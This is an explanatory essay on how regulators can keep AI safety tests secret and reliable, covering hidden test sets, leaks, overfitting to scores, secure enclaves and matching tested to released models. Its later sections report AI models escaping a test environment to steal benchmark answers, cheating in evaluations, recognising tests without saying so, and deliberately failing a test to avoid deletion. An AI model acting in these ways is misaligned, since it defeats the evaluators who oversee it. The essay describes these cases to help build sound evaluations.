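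Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press that critics called the EPA's test procedures predictable and outdated, which had made cheating relatively easy. In a letter to all carmakers on 25 September, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), the agency told them to expect extra tests for defeat devices, under any driving conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. It warned that these tests could lengthen certification, but didn't say what they were. "They don't need to know," said Chris Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, as quoted in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* (Cook, 2015).

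On 2 November the tests led the EPA to accuse Volkswagen of fitting a defeat device to a second group of diesels, with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The agency said in its notice that the software began relaxing the emissions controls 1,370 seconds after the engine started, one second after the initial phases of the standard test ended. In January 2017 the EPA announced that it had found undisclosed software in about 104,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles through the same testing programme.

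It is hard to say how much of this success came from secrecy, because the EPA was also testing more cars under more varied conditions and now knew what to look for. A published road test might have caught some of these vehicles too. But a carmaker that knew the route and duration could have programmed its cars to recognise the test, as Volkswagen had done with the laboratory test.

Apollo Research's experiment with o3 suggests that an AI model can behave better when it thinks it is being tested, even if its developer never intended this. A hidden test will therefore help only if it is unknown to the applicant and looks like ordinary use to the model. Even a thousand new requests could miss the problem if they follow the familiar format of a safety benchmark.

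### Measured effects of predictable checks

Air pollution monitoring in the United States gives better evidence of the effects of a predictable schedule, because the schedule creates a natural experiment. Many fine-particle monitors run only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes in advance. A six-day cycle rotates through every day of the week, so monitored days should be no cleaner than other days unless somebody is reacting to the monitoring.

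The economist Eric Zou tested this in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) using satellite measurements, which cover the days when the monitors are off. Particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was larger when pollution was high and a city was at more risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the reductions. The monitors correctly recorded air that was cleaner than usual, so nobody had to falsify a reading.

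Zou's figure of 1.6 percent is a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its likely size. A city's air depends on the weather and on thousands of drivers and businesses, most of whom have never heard of the monitoring schedule. An AI applicant controls every one of its experiments, so if it knew which ones the regulator would repeat, it could respond far more completely than a city can.

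A drug manufacturer's position is closer to an AI company's, because one firm controls what an inspector will find. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that FDA inspectors usually arrived at American plants unannounced but gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. When the FDA tried inspecting plants in India with little or no notice, from January 2014 to July 2015, the share of inspections ending in its most serious finding rose by almost 60 percent, according to journalist Katherine Eban's *Bottle of Lies* (2019).

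Eban also describes how inspectors reached a plant in Toansa owned by Ranbaxy, an Indian drug company, a day before the staff expected them and found workers backdating documents. The FDA banned the plant's products from the United States that month. The agency said staff had retested failing materials until they got an acceptable result, and had not reported the failures. An AI developer would be doing the same if it ran the hacking-help test five times and submitted only the pass.

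The 60 percent increase probably overstates the effect of surprise. The FDA did not choose plants at random for short notice, and it was already paying more attention to Indian manufacturers, because Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty in 2013 to selling adulterated drugs. The agency evidently still found the results persuasive, since in May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

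A randomised trial in Denmark found no such benefit. Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors checked each hospital against up to 113 indicators of good practice. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how often the two groups fell short.

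The Danish result may not conflict with the Indian one. A hospital can't easily change how hundreds of staff treat patients in the few weeks before an inspection, and it may have little to hide, whereas a drug plant can backdate its records over a weekend. Surprise should matter most when the inspected party can alter the evidence quickly and easily, as an AI company could by rewriting a file of scores in minutes.

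### Pre-approval testing in China

China already runs something like hidden tests on AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

The published part of the process is detailed. A technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, requires each company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining state power to discrimination and breach of copyright. The model answers at least 1,000 of these questions, drawn at random by the company, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it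 should answer. The refusal rate must be at least 95 percent for the first set and at most 5 percent for the second.

Officials then test the service with their own questions, which the CAC does not publish. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of these questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed at first, for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what had gone wrong, made some guesses and adjustments, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

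Chinese providers know the categories and the pass marks for their own tests but not the officials' questions, and at least some learn little about why they failed. This makes it harder to train a model on the exact questions, though companies that share what they were asked can presumably reconstruct some of them. Secrecy also gives a company a reason to make its model refuse anything doubtful, which the 5 percent limit is meant to restrain. There appears to be no public evidence on whether the officials' questions have ever exposed a false self-assessment. Since much of the testing enforces political censorship, a pass is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be elsewhere.

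### The unpublished American framework

The United States has shown its assessment process to the companies but not to the public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Within the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

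Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The government has refused to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about it, and on 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The seven-page framework is one of the 30.

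This arrangement does little to prevent fraud. The companies with a reason to game the process have read its rules, while outside researchers who might notice a weak test have not. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

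The classified benchmark could be more useful against cheating. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify whether developers may see the tasks or the threshold. If they can't, a company that wants to avoid extra scrutiny will have difficulty tuning its model to score just below the threshold. The drawback is uncertainty for developers, who don't yet know how the agencies will set the threshold, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq.

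Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A benchmark of hacking tasks could help attackers, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that a government would want to keep what it learns about offensive capabilities to itself. But it also notes that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson gave a broader justification than national security, telling reporters that the government had no duty to broadcast information merely because it was unclassified.

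### Fair notice and arbitrary power

Hidden tests raise the old legal problem of fair notice. In 1995 a federal appeals court cancelled a $25,000 fine the EPA had imposed on General Electric, because the company could not have worked out from the published rules how the agency interpreted them. A company that loses months of sales after failing a secret test could make a similar complaint, particularly if it had passed every test it knew about.

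Officials can also abuse secrecy. A regulator could give harder tests to a company it disliked, or let a friendly one pass easily, and nobody outside could tell. Allen (2026) makes this argument for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, and points out that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company that set limits on the use of its technology. Londoño (2026) worries about cronyism in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, and adds that people will suspect it even when officials behave properly. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out.

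The American framework is open to all these complaints because it hides the rules. A regulator can instead publish its requirements and pass marks and keep only the test items secret. The EPA came close to this in its 2015 letter. The ban on defeat devices was public, and so was the rule that let the agency test cars under any normal driving conditions. Carmakers didn't know the route, but they didn't need to know it to obey the ban. Londoño similarly accepts that officials may hide details that would help an attacker, but objects to their hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it.

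Publishing the pass mark is not quite enough for AI, because what the mark means depends on how difficult the test items are. Suppose the regulator's hidden jailbreaks work twice as well as those in the applicant's hacking-help test. A model that honestly passed the applicant's test with 0.8 percent would score about 1.6 percent on the regulator's and fail. The regulator could reduce the problem by publishing sample requests, its rules for writing new ones, and the scores of several released models on the hidden set. An applicant could then run the same models on its own requests and compare the scores to see whether its test was too easy.

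To limit favouritism, the regulator could draw every applicant's hidden items from the same pool and record the hash of each selection before the test, so that it couldn't swap in harder items later. It should also treat a bad score on a hidden test mainly as a reason to investigate. For example, when the EPA's road tests showed high emissions, the agency looked for forbidden software, and that software was the legal violation.

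Disclosing the test after the decision would let others check the regulator's work. The applicant could see the items, its model's replies and the marks, and the public could see the scores and a description of the test. Items that would help an attacker could stay classified. American practice has recently moved away from disclosure. According to the Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The article contrasts this with car safety, where government investigators publish their crash-test data.

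An applicant that fails also needs a way to appeal. Appeals could go to a small panel that is independent of the officials who ran the test and cleared to see the hidden items. The panel would decide whether an item fell outside the published requirement or whether a grader had marked a harmless reply as harmful. If it upheld the complaint, the regulator could retest the model with new items. Applicants would have an incentive to appeal every failure just to see more of the hidden test, so the panel should show them only the disputed items, which the regulator should then retire.

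## Private test sets and how they leak

A regulator that retires every test item an applicant has seen needs a supply of new ones. A private test set consists of items that the regulator or an independent body holds and never gives to applicants. It works only while the items stay secret, and an applicant can learn about them even if nobody steals a file.

### Building the set

Suppose the regulator wants a private version of the hacking-help test. Its specialists might write 6,000 requests, following a published specification that sets how many cover each kind of attack and how many use jailbreaks. They should do this without commercial AI models, because testing a draft request on a company's chatbot sends it to the company.

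Other specialists then check that each request asks for harmful help, and that two graders would give the same reply the same mark. The regulator can also use its own computers to try the requests on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It should drop most requests that every model refuses or every model answers, since they don't help tell models apart.

Next, the regulator splits the requests at random, which makes the resulting sets about equally difficult. It might publish 3,000 as a practice set, hide 2,000 for official tests and keep 1,000 in reserve. If the regulator writes the hidden requests later, it has to match their difficulty to the practice set's, for example by checking that several released models score about the same on both.

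After a test, the regulator should tell the applicant only what the decision requires, which may be just pass or fail. Once the regulator has used a test item several times, it can retire and publish that item.

### MLCommons AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with industry and universities, runs a large test of this kind called AILuminate. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable replies to requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Three contractors wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. One set is for practice, and MLCommons published a tenth of it and offers the rest on request. The other is secret and determines the official grade.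 MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can add to the official set and use to check whether models do worse on new prompts than on old ones.

MLCommons also keeps its grader secret. Several AI models judge each reply, and MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. A company with a copy of the grader could use it as a filter, blocking every reply the grader would reject. Its chatbot would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe, even if the company had never seen a hidden prompt.

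A chatbot earns AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, if it gives unacceptable replies to no more than 0.1 percent of prompts. The other four grades depend on a reference rate, which comes from the two best-scoring small open-weight models. A chatbot gets Very Good if its rate of unacceptable replies is at most half the reference rate, and Poor if it is at least three times as high. Relative grades help buyers compare products, but a regulator would probably want a fixed limit, so that a model couldn't pass merely because its rivals were bad.

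Each test in this version is a single request and reply, and none of the requests imitates an expert attacker. Ghosh and colleagues report a related study in which the company PRISM Eval automatically adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking. Its success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds. A good grade on fixed prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist someone who keeps trying.

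AILuminate has since grown to include safety tests in English, French and Chinese, with over 24,000 prompts per language, and jailbreak tests in English, according to the MLCommons website. In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced plans to start building a system that year to keep the prompts fresh. The system will replace prompts when measurements show that they have stopped working well, not on fixed dates. Each time, it will recalculate the balance of topics and difficulty and order new prompts to fill the gaps.

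The measurements come from item response theory, a method that designers of school and medical exams use. In a common version, the probability that a model handles an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If many developers' models have trained on a leaked item, weak models will handle it as well as strong ones, and a will fall towards zero. A falling a is a useful warning, though it can't reveal who leaked the item, and it may miss a leak to a single company.

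MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, while the median of 26 benchmarks was 5. The comparison may favor AILuminate somewhat, because its designers had worked through what appears to be an early version of BenchRisk's checklist. MLCommons also plans to let volunteers and members of the public write prompts, which should make the prompts more varied but also means more people will know some of them.

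### Running the test where the applicant can't record it

Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that when outside testers send their requests to the developer's computers, the developer receives every item in full and may store it. A single official run could therefore expose the whole hidden set. Developers can promise not to keep the requests, but the tester has no easy way to check.

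Thousands of harmful requests would set off a developer's abuse alarms, so MLCommons arranges approved channels in advance. The developer then knows which requests belong to the test, and a dishonest developer could save them or answer them with a more cautious model.

A regulator that tests its own copy of the model avoids these leaks. NIST's AITE programme, which started in July 2026, already tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a sealed environment, although its first tasks concern image analysis, not safety. But companies are much less willing to hand over the files of their most valuable models.

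A secure enclave might satisfy both sides. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind and its partners had used one to test a Gemini model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

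1. One party starts the enclave with software that both have agreed on.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of that software, and each party checks it against the version it approved.
3. The developer sends its model and the tester sends its prompts, both encrypted on the way.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
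5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own prompts in a second test. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the British AISI had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Encryption added less than 5 percent to the computation, and Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

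The pilot still required AVERI to trust Google. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that AVERI couldn't inspect, and rewriting the code would have taken too long. Google also owned the cloud computers, and its services verified the chip's signed report. The pilot therefore protects well against an accidental leak but less well against a company determined to see the prompts. A regulator could partly fix this by using computers the applicant doesn't own. The pilot used only one chip, and the largest models would need many linked together.

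### Gaps between practice and hidden scores

If an applicant trains its model on the practice items, the model's score on those items should rise more than its score on the hidden ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI used this idea to check GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. They matched the new problems to the old ones on the number of steps in the solution, the size of the answers and how well people could solve them.

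Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems, a sign of having memorised them, tended to drop more. But differences in that probability accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops, so memorisation was probably not the whole explanation.

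Later research suggests that leaks are common and may matter more as models grow. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that leaked test items raised scores more in larger models and when there was more leaked material.

A gap between a model's scores on old and new test problems isn't proof of fraud. In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones, according to research that Truong and colleagues cite. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, but the developer could have trained on the older problems by accident. Those problems and their solutions had been on the web for years, and a company that trains on much of the web will pick up test items.

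The hidden items may also be harder. Scale AI found in 2025 that GPT-5 solved about 23 percent of the public problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, but about 15 percent of a private set. The private problems came from start-up companies' code and the public ones from open-source projects, so the private code may have been less familiar to the model or more difficult. A company that uses a practice set as intended, to find and fix weaknesses, will also often improve more on those items than on others.

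Suppose a model gives helpful replies to 8 of 1,000 practice requests in the hacking-help test and to 24 of 1,000 hidden ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. The regulator could then test models finished before it published the practice set. If they show a similar gap, the hidden requests are probably harder. If they don't, the regulator has good reason to search the applicant's training data for the practice requests and to ask how they got there. Either way, the 2.4 percent rate on the hidden requests suggests the model fails the 1 percent requirement.

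The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the applicant was honest either, because both scores will rise together if the applicant has also obtained the hidden items. The regulator can detect this only by comparing both scores with a score on reserve items that no applicant could have seen.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

People with a legitimate reason to see the test items can also give an applicant an advantage. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent, far above any earlier model. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

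Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the explanation, so those problems can't have served as a check on the December score. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to Fortune (2025).

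Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but acknowledged that it could have told the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's own result could have differed for innocent reasons, since OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's access to the test had also contributed.

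As of November 2026, OpenAI still had exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. AILuminate has a milder version of the same conflict of interest, because employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped design it. MLCommons required the contractors who wrote the prompts to keep them confidential, and it didn't share the prompts broadly with the design groups.

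A regulator should pay for its test items from public money or a general levy, never from one applicant's funds. It should let each employee see only the items they need and record who opens them. If it gives each person slightly different wording, it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

### What repeated scores give away

An applicant can learn about hidden test items from its scores alone. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an applicant submits 100 models that each answer by a different random rule. Each scores about 50 percent, some slightly higher by luck. The applicant then builds a final model that answers by majority vote of the 100, reversing the answers of every model that scored below half. Each model's vote is now very slightly more likely to be right than wrong on this test, and the combined vote scores about 60 percent. With 700 models, the final model would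 score about 75 percent on the test but still 50 percent on new questions.

In 2015, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt used the trick to rise from about 150th to sixth place on the leaderboard of an old medical-prediction contest. He made 700 submissions and never looked at the contest's data.

An AI company could submit one version of its model that refuses any request mentioning passwords and another that refuses any mentioning email. Comparing the scores would help it work out what the hidden requests are about. AILuminate might be somewhat vulnerable to this. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses about half of the prompts and the same secret grader as the official test. Developers can use the results internally, so a company that ran it many times could gradually learn what the grader accepts.

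Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed a defence for machine-learning contests in *The Ladder* (2015). The organiser keeps a record of the best error rate so far and chooses a minimum step, η, such as 1 percentage point. The organiser then measures each new model's error on the hidden items. If the new error beats the record by more than η, the organiser announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and it becomes the new record. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old record.

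A competitor whose model doesn't clearly improve learns almost nothing, so it can't add up hundreds of tiny lucky differences. The record can improve only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, which leaves relatively few possible sequences of announcements, and therefore few ways for a competitor to adapt its models to the hidden items. Blum and Hardt proved that with n hidden items and k submissions, and a suitable η, the announced record will very probably differ from the true best error rate by at most a constant multiple of

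(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

If the organiser announces exact scores, the voting trick can produce an error of about √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. A hundred times as many submissions would make that error ten times larger, but would barely change the Ladder's bound, where k appears only inside a logarithm. But halving the Ladder's bound takes roughly eight times as many items.

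Certification can be simpler, because the regulator can announce only pass or fail. An applicant that keeps failing gets the same answer every time, so it could have chosen its whole series of models in advance. Suppose the hidden test has 3,000 requests and the limit is 1 percent. A model with a true rate of 1.5 percent has about a 1 percent chance of passing. If the applicant submits ten such models, the chance that any of them passes is at most about 10 percent, however it responds to each failure. The regulator could allow a few attempts and then switch to new items.

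Applicants will want more than a bare "fail" so that they can fix the problem. The reusable holdout, a method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, offers a compromise. The regulator compares the practice score with the hidden score. If they are close, it reports only the practice score, which the applicant already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. The regulator can answer a great many queries this way, but it must replace the hidden items after revealing a set number of large differences.

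These guarantees apply only to what an applicant can learn from scores. They offer no protection if it has stored the items themselves.

### When the model defeats the secrecy

A model can also try to get the test answers without anyone at the company intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a freely available benchmark called ExploitGym. The models escaped from the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the benchmark's solutions. According to Fortune (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, running without the safeguards that might normally limit cyberattacks.

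*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts how the models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and reached the database containing the solutions. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had done it. OpenAI later brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

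Smaller violations are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in some runs, from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that each model had 475 runs.

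The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the task, and probed the testing software for answers. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it tried to get into AISI's testing systems from an outside service. AISI used another AI model to find the violations and warns that this search may have missed some. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

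Asking the models about their cheating is not a reliable check. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

None of this is fraud by OpenAI. Nothing suggests that it told its models to steal the solutions, and it would have had little reason to, since stolen answers make a model look more dangerous. It would be fraud if an applicant knew that a favourable score came from stolen answers and submitted it as genuine, or deliberately left the answers within reach. METR's trouble in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model's cheating can ruin a measurement even when the people involved are honest.

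The regulator should keep the answers on a separate system that the model can't reach and mark the replies after the run. It could also leave a false set of answers in the test environment to catch a model that copies them.

### Unseen items and recognised tests

A model may detect that it is being tested even when every item is new to it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for this, the model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

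Some models change their answers because of something they notice during a test. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note about deleting high-scoring models. It worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. A regulator would have recorded a low capability, even though nobody at the company had falsified anything and o3 had not seen the questions before the test.

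The regulator could make its test requests harder to recognise by modelling them on real conversations, with users' consent, and mixing them with ordinary tasks. Like Apollo Research, O'Brien wants outside testers to have access to the model's internals. O'Brien also recommends stronger monitoring after release, when the model's behaviour no longer depends on how convincing the test was.

A company could fraudulently exploit the same ability by training its model to behave well whenever it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to do. The model's results might look just like those of a model that had learned this behaviour by accident, so the regulator would need the training records to tell the two apart.

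### Small sets and faulty items

Good items are expensive, so a regulator may be tempted to make do with a few hundred. If a model handles 90 percent of 300 items correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or about 3.4 points either way. The regulator couldn't reliably tell this model from one that scored 92 percent. Strict limits need even more items. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model helps with fewer than 1 percent of hacking requests, 300 requests would be just enough, and only if the model helped with none of them.

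With AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts, the margin of error at a score of 90 percent is about half a percentage point. The true margin is probably wider, because the formula assumes independent items and the contractors could have written some prompts as variations on others. A regulator with little money could choose items whose difficulty is close to the pass mark, which provide the most information. It could also treat a narrow pass as inconclusive and draw on its reserve of unused items.

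A serious objection to private test sets is that outsiders can't check the quality of the hidden items. Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems and other experts vetted them, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The June update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. With that many mistakes in its answer key, a dangerous-capability test would mark correct answers as wrong and make a model look safer than it was.

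Truong and colleagues reply that a test can keep its content private and make its design public. They point to the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its questions stay secret until students have taken it, but its owner publishes what the test measures, how it builds the test, and studies of how well scores predict university grades. An AI regulator could similarly publish how often its graders disagree.

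Somebody had to work through FrontierMath's problems to find the errors, which published statistics might not have exposed. The regulator should also pay outside specialists who don't work for any applicant to solve or mark a random sample of the hidden items before each round of testing. Epoch AI's review showed that AI models can now do much of this checking, but the regulator would have to run them on its own computers.

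## Checking that the tested model is the one released

An applicant can pass every check described so far by giving the regulator a more cautious model than the one it sells. The observer would watch a genuine test, the reruns would match the submitted scores, and even a hidden test would give accurate results, but for a model that customers don't use. This is hard to prevent, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as the same model.

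### What has to match

For medicines, the clearly defined product that Carpenter and Ezell consider a condition of approval regulation is a molecule. What people use under the name of an AI model is an assembly of parts, and the company can change most of them in minutes. A test result applies to the released product only if all of these match:

- the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds
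- the system instructions, text that the company places before every user's request
- the safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and replies
- the tools, such as web search or a computer on which the model can run programs
- the settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers
- the routing, the rules that decide which of several models answers a request

Routing is easy to overlook. OpenAI's GPT-5 launched in 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. Suppose a certified model gives usable help with 0.8 percent of hacking requests, but at busy times the company diverts a tenth of all requests to a cheaper model that helps with 10 percent. The public then gets help with about 1.7 percent of hacking requests (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 10), well over the 1 percent limit, even though the certified model is running as tested.

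### The generic-drug scandal

Since 1984, American law has let companies sell a generic copy of a drug without repeating the original clinical trials. They need to show only that their product is bioequivalent to the brand-name drug, meaning that it delivers about the same amount of the same ingredient into the blood at about the same speed. A laboratory usually gives both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures how much of the drug is in their blood over the following hours. A company whose tablet dissolves badly can cheat by sending the laboratory the brand-name drug twice, once disguised as its own, so that the two results match almost perfectly.

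The scandal came to light because Mylan, a generic manufacturer, suspected that FDA staff were favouring its rivals. Mylan hired private detectives and took their evidence to Congress in 1988, and several FDA employees later pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments. Investigators also examined the companies' applications, and in 1989 Vitarine Pharmaceuticals admitted that it had used the brand-name blood-pressure drug Dyazide in place of its own version in equivalence tests. In 1991, Bolar Pharmaceutical pleaded guilty to charges that included lying to the FDA, and agreed to pay a $10 million fine.

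The laboratory's records could not have exposed such a swap, because the volunteers and the blood measurements were real. Detecting it required analysing the tablets themselves, so in 1990 the FDA began requiring laboratories to keep reserve samples of both products for at least five years. Each sample had to be large enough to repeat the standard quality tests five times.

The company ships one large supply, and the laboratory picks at random which tablets to give the volunteers and which to store. If the company chose the reserve, it could send brand-name tablets for the volunteers and its own to be stored. The laboratory also may not return the reserve to the company. An FDA inspector can later compare the stored tablets with those on sale.

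### A reserve copy of the model

An AI tester can take its reserve sample from the computers that run the experiments. The applicant installs the whole system on them, including the filters and instructions. Before sending the first request, the tester copies the files directly from those computers and computes their hash, instead of accepting a copy that the applicant prepared separately. The regulator or an independent custodian stores the copy. After release, inspectors compare the files on randomly chosen company servers with the stored ones. If 5 percent of the servers hold different files, checking 60 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60).

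A model is in most ways a better reserve sample than a tablet. It doesn't decay, testing doesn't use it up, and it can match the released model exactly. Storage is also cheap, since 400 billion weights at two bytes each take up about 800 gigabytes. The drawback is that someone could steal the files, which are the company's most valuable product.

The custodian could reduce this risk by holding only the hash and leaving the files with the company. The hash would still show whether a server holds a different model. But if the company lost or deleted the tested files, nobody could rerun an experiment or find out how the two models differed. A better compromise is for the custodian to store the files encrypted on a computer with no network connection and give the key to a separate body.

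### What a fingerprint proves

A matching hash proves that a server holds the certified files, but not that it is using them. A company could keep the certified weights on every server for inspectors to find, but load other weights into memory to serve customers. An inspector therefore has to examine the running software as well as the disk.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the instructions, filters, tool definitions and routing rules, which also have to match between the tested and released versions. The tester should hash these too and put all the hashes in one signed list.

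Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. This changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost as before. The simplest rule is to require the applicant to test the version it will serve and register any other version separately.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure enclaves, which can keep test items hidden from an applicant, can also show which model a computer is running. The method relies on the chip's signed report of its software and is called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a procedure that begins like the double-blind test of Gemini and adds two steps to connect the result to later use of the model:

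1. After running the test, the enclave signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the result. It publishes the statement in a public log.
2. When a customer wants to use the model, another enclave looks up the statement and refuses to run if the hash of its own model is different. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the request and the test result.

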